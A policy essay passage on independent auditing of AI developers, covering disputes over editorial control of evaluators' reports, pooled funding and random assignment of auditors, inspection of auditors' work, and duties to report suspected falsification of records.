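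Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two unnamed people familiar with the private negotiations, who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish and were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October.

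Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

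The companies have trade secrets to protect, but a right to approve a report goes further than a right to remove secrets from it, because a company could also block an embarrassing conclusion that reveals no secrets. Secrets also aren't always easy to separate from findings. One person told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk.

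A better contract would let the developer remove only the kinds of information it lists, such as details of a model's design, and would send disputes to an independent reviewer who has signed the same confidentiality agreement. The published report could mark the place and approximate length of each redaction. If the developer removed a server's name from a finding that an incident record was missing, readers would still learn that the record was missing.

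Evaluators may also hold back without being ordered to. METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face breach in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

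This pressure comes from the need for access, so it would remain even if someone else paid the evaluators. One proposal in the negotiations might increase it. To prevent leaks, the companies discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If the bar applied to whole organisations as well as individual staff, a small evaluator could come to depend on a single company.

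### Pooled funding and assigned auditors

In a pooled system, every large developer would pay into a common fund, which would pay the auditors. If six developers each needed an annual audit costing $2 million, the fund would need $12 million a year. A developer at the Illinois threshold of $500 million in revenue would pay 0.4 per cent of its revenue if the shares were equal, and less if larger companies contributed more.

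The fund would also have to pay enough for thorough work. An auditing expert asked Human Rights Watch why a supplier would choose a firm that spends three days on an audit over a cheaper one that spends half a day. AI developers will also be tempted to choose the cheaper firm. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of an AAL-2 audit at $1 million or more, so anyone who sees a $200,000 bid for the same work should ask which tests the auditor intends to skip, the same question the cheap reports in Gujarat raised. Publishing the fee and the number of staff days would make such bids easier to spot.

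If developers could still pick their auditors, however, they could favour lenient ones, and the fund would still pay those auditors. A regulator or another independent body would therefore need to assign them. Purely random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, where dozens of audit firms could all take the same kinds of samples. Only a few organisations can audit an AI developer, and some may have worked for that developer or a close competitor. The regulator could exclude auditors with a conflict of interest and then choose at random from the rest. A developer could object to an assignment only if it gave a reason.

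Auditors also need time to learn how an AI company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when a client is complex. A three-year term would let the auditor learn the developer's systems without having to please the developer to keep the job. The audit firm could replace a third of its team each year to limit the familiarity that may have affected returning factory auditors.

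Assigning auditors to developers moves the power to choose them from the developer to whoever makes the assignment. A regulator under political pressure could send a weak auditor to a favoured company or a hostile one to a critic. Publicly drawing auditors at random from a published list would reduce this risk, although officials would still decide who was on the list.

### Checking the auditors, and what they must report

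A body like the board that inspects American accounting firms could repeat some of an AI auditor's checks. Suppose an auditor says it traced 200 alerts through a developer's records but invented the results for 20 of them. If inspectors repeat 40 of the checks, chosen at random, they have about a 99 per cent chance of including at least one invented result. If the auditor invented only one, the chance is 20 per cent. The inspectors should keep their selection secret until they begin, because KPMG altered past audit work after receiving leaked information about which audits would be inspected.

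Back-checks suited Gujarat because engineers could measure the same chimney again a few days later. Inspectors of AI audits could repeat a test on a stored model or retrace an alert through preserved records. They couldn't repeat an interview in the same way, because the employee would already have heard the questions. Paying auditors for accuracy would also be hard, since nobody has a reliable count of a developer's hidden incidents, and paying for each problem found would encourage auditors to report trivial ones. Inspectors could instead judge whether the auditor drew its own sample, followed up mismatches and kept evidence for its conclusions.

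Regulators could also require an auditor to report suspected falsification. American law already requires something similar of public companies' auditors. If an auditor finds a probable illegal act with a material effect on the accounts, and senior managers and the board fail to deal with it properly, the auditor must report this formally to the board. The company then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission, and if it doesn't, the auditor must do so.

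An AI auditor's duty to report to the regulator could begin when a mismatch is still unexplained after the developer has had a short time to respond, and the auditor has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone altered or withheld records. Before asking for an explanation, the auditor would secure its own copies of the evidence, because the request also warns the developer. A lower threshold would flood the regulator with reports of clock errors and missing forms. Requiring proof would delay the report too long, since the auditor may need the regulator's powers to get that proof.

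A legal duty to report suspicions would help an auditor resist a client's pressure, because the auditor could say that the law leaves it no choice. But the duty might give a timid auditor a reason to avoid looking, since an auditor that never compares the incident log with the alerts will never have a suspicion to report. The duty should therefore come with a minimum set of tests, and the inspectors should check that the auditor carried them out.
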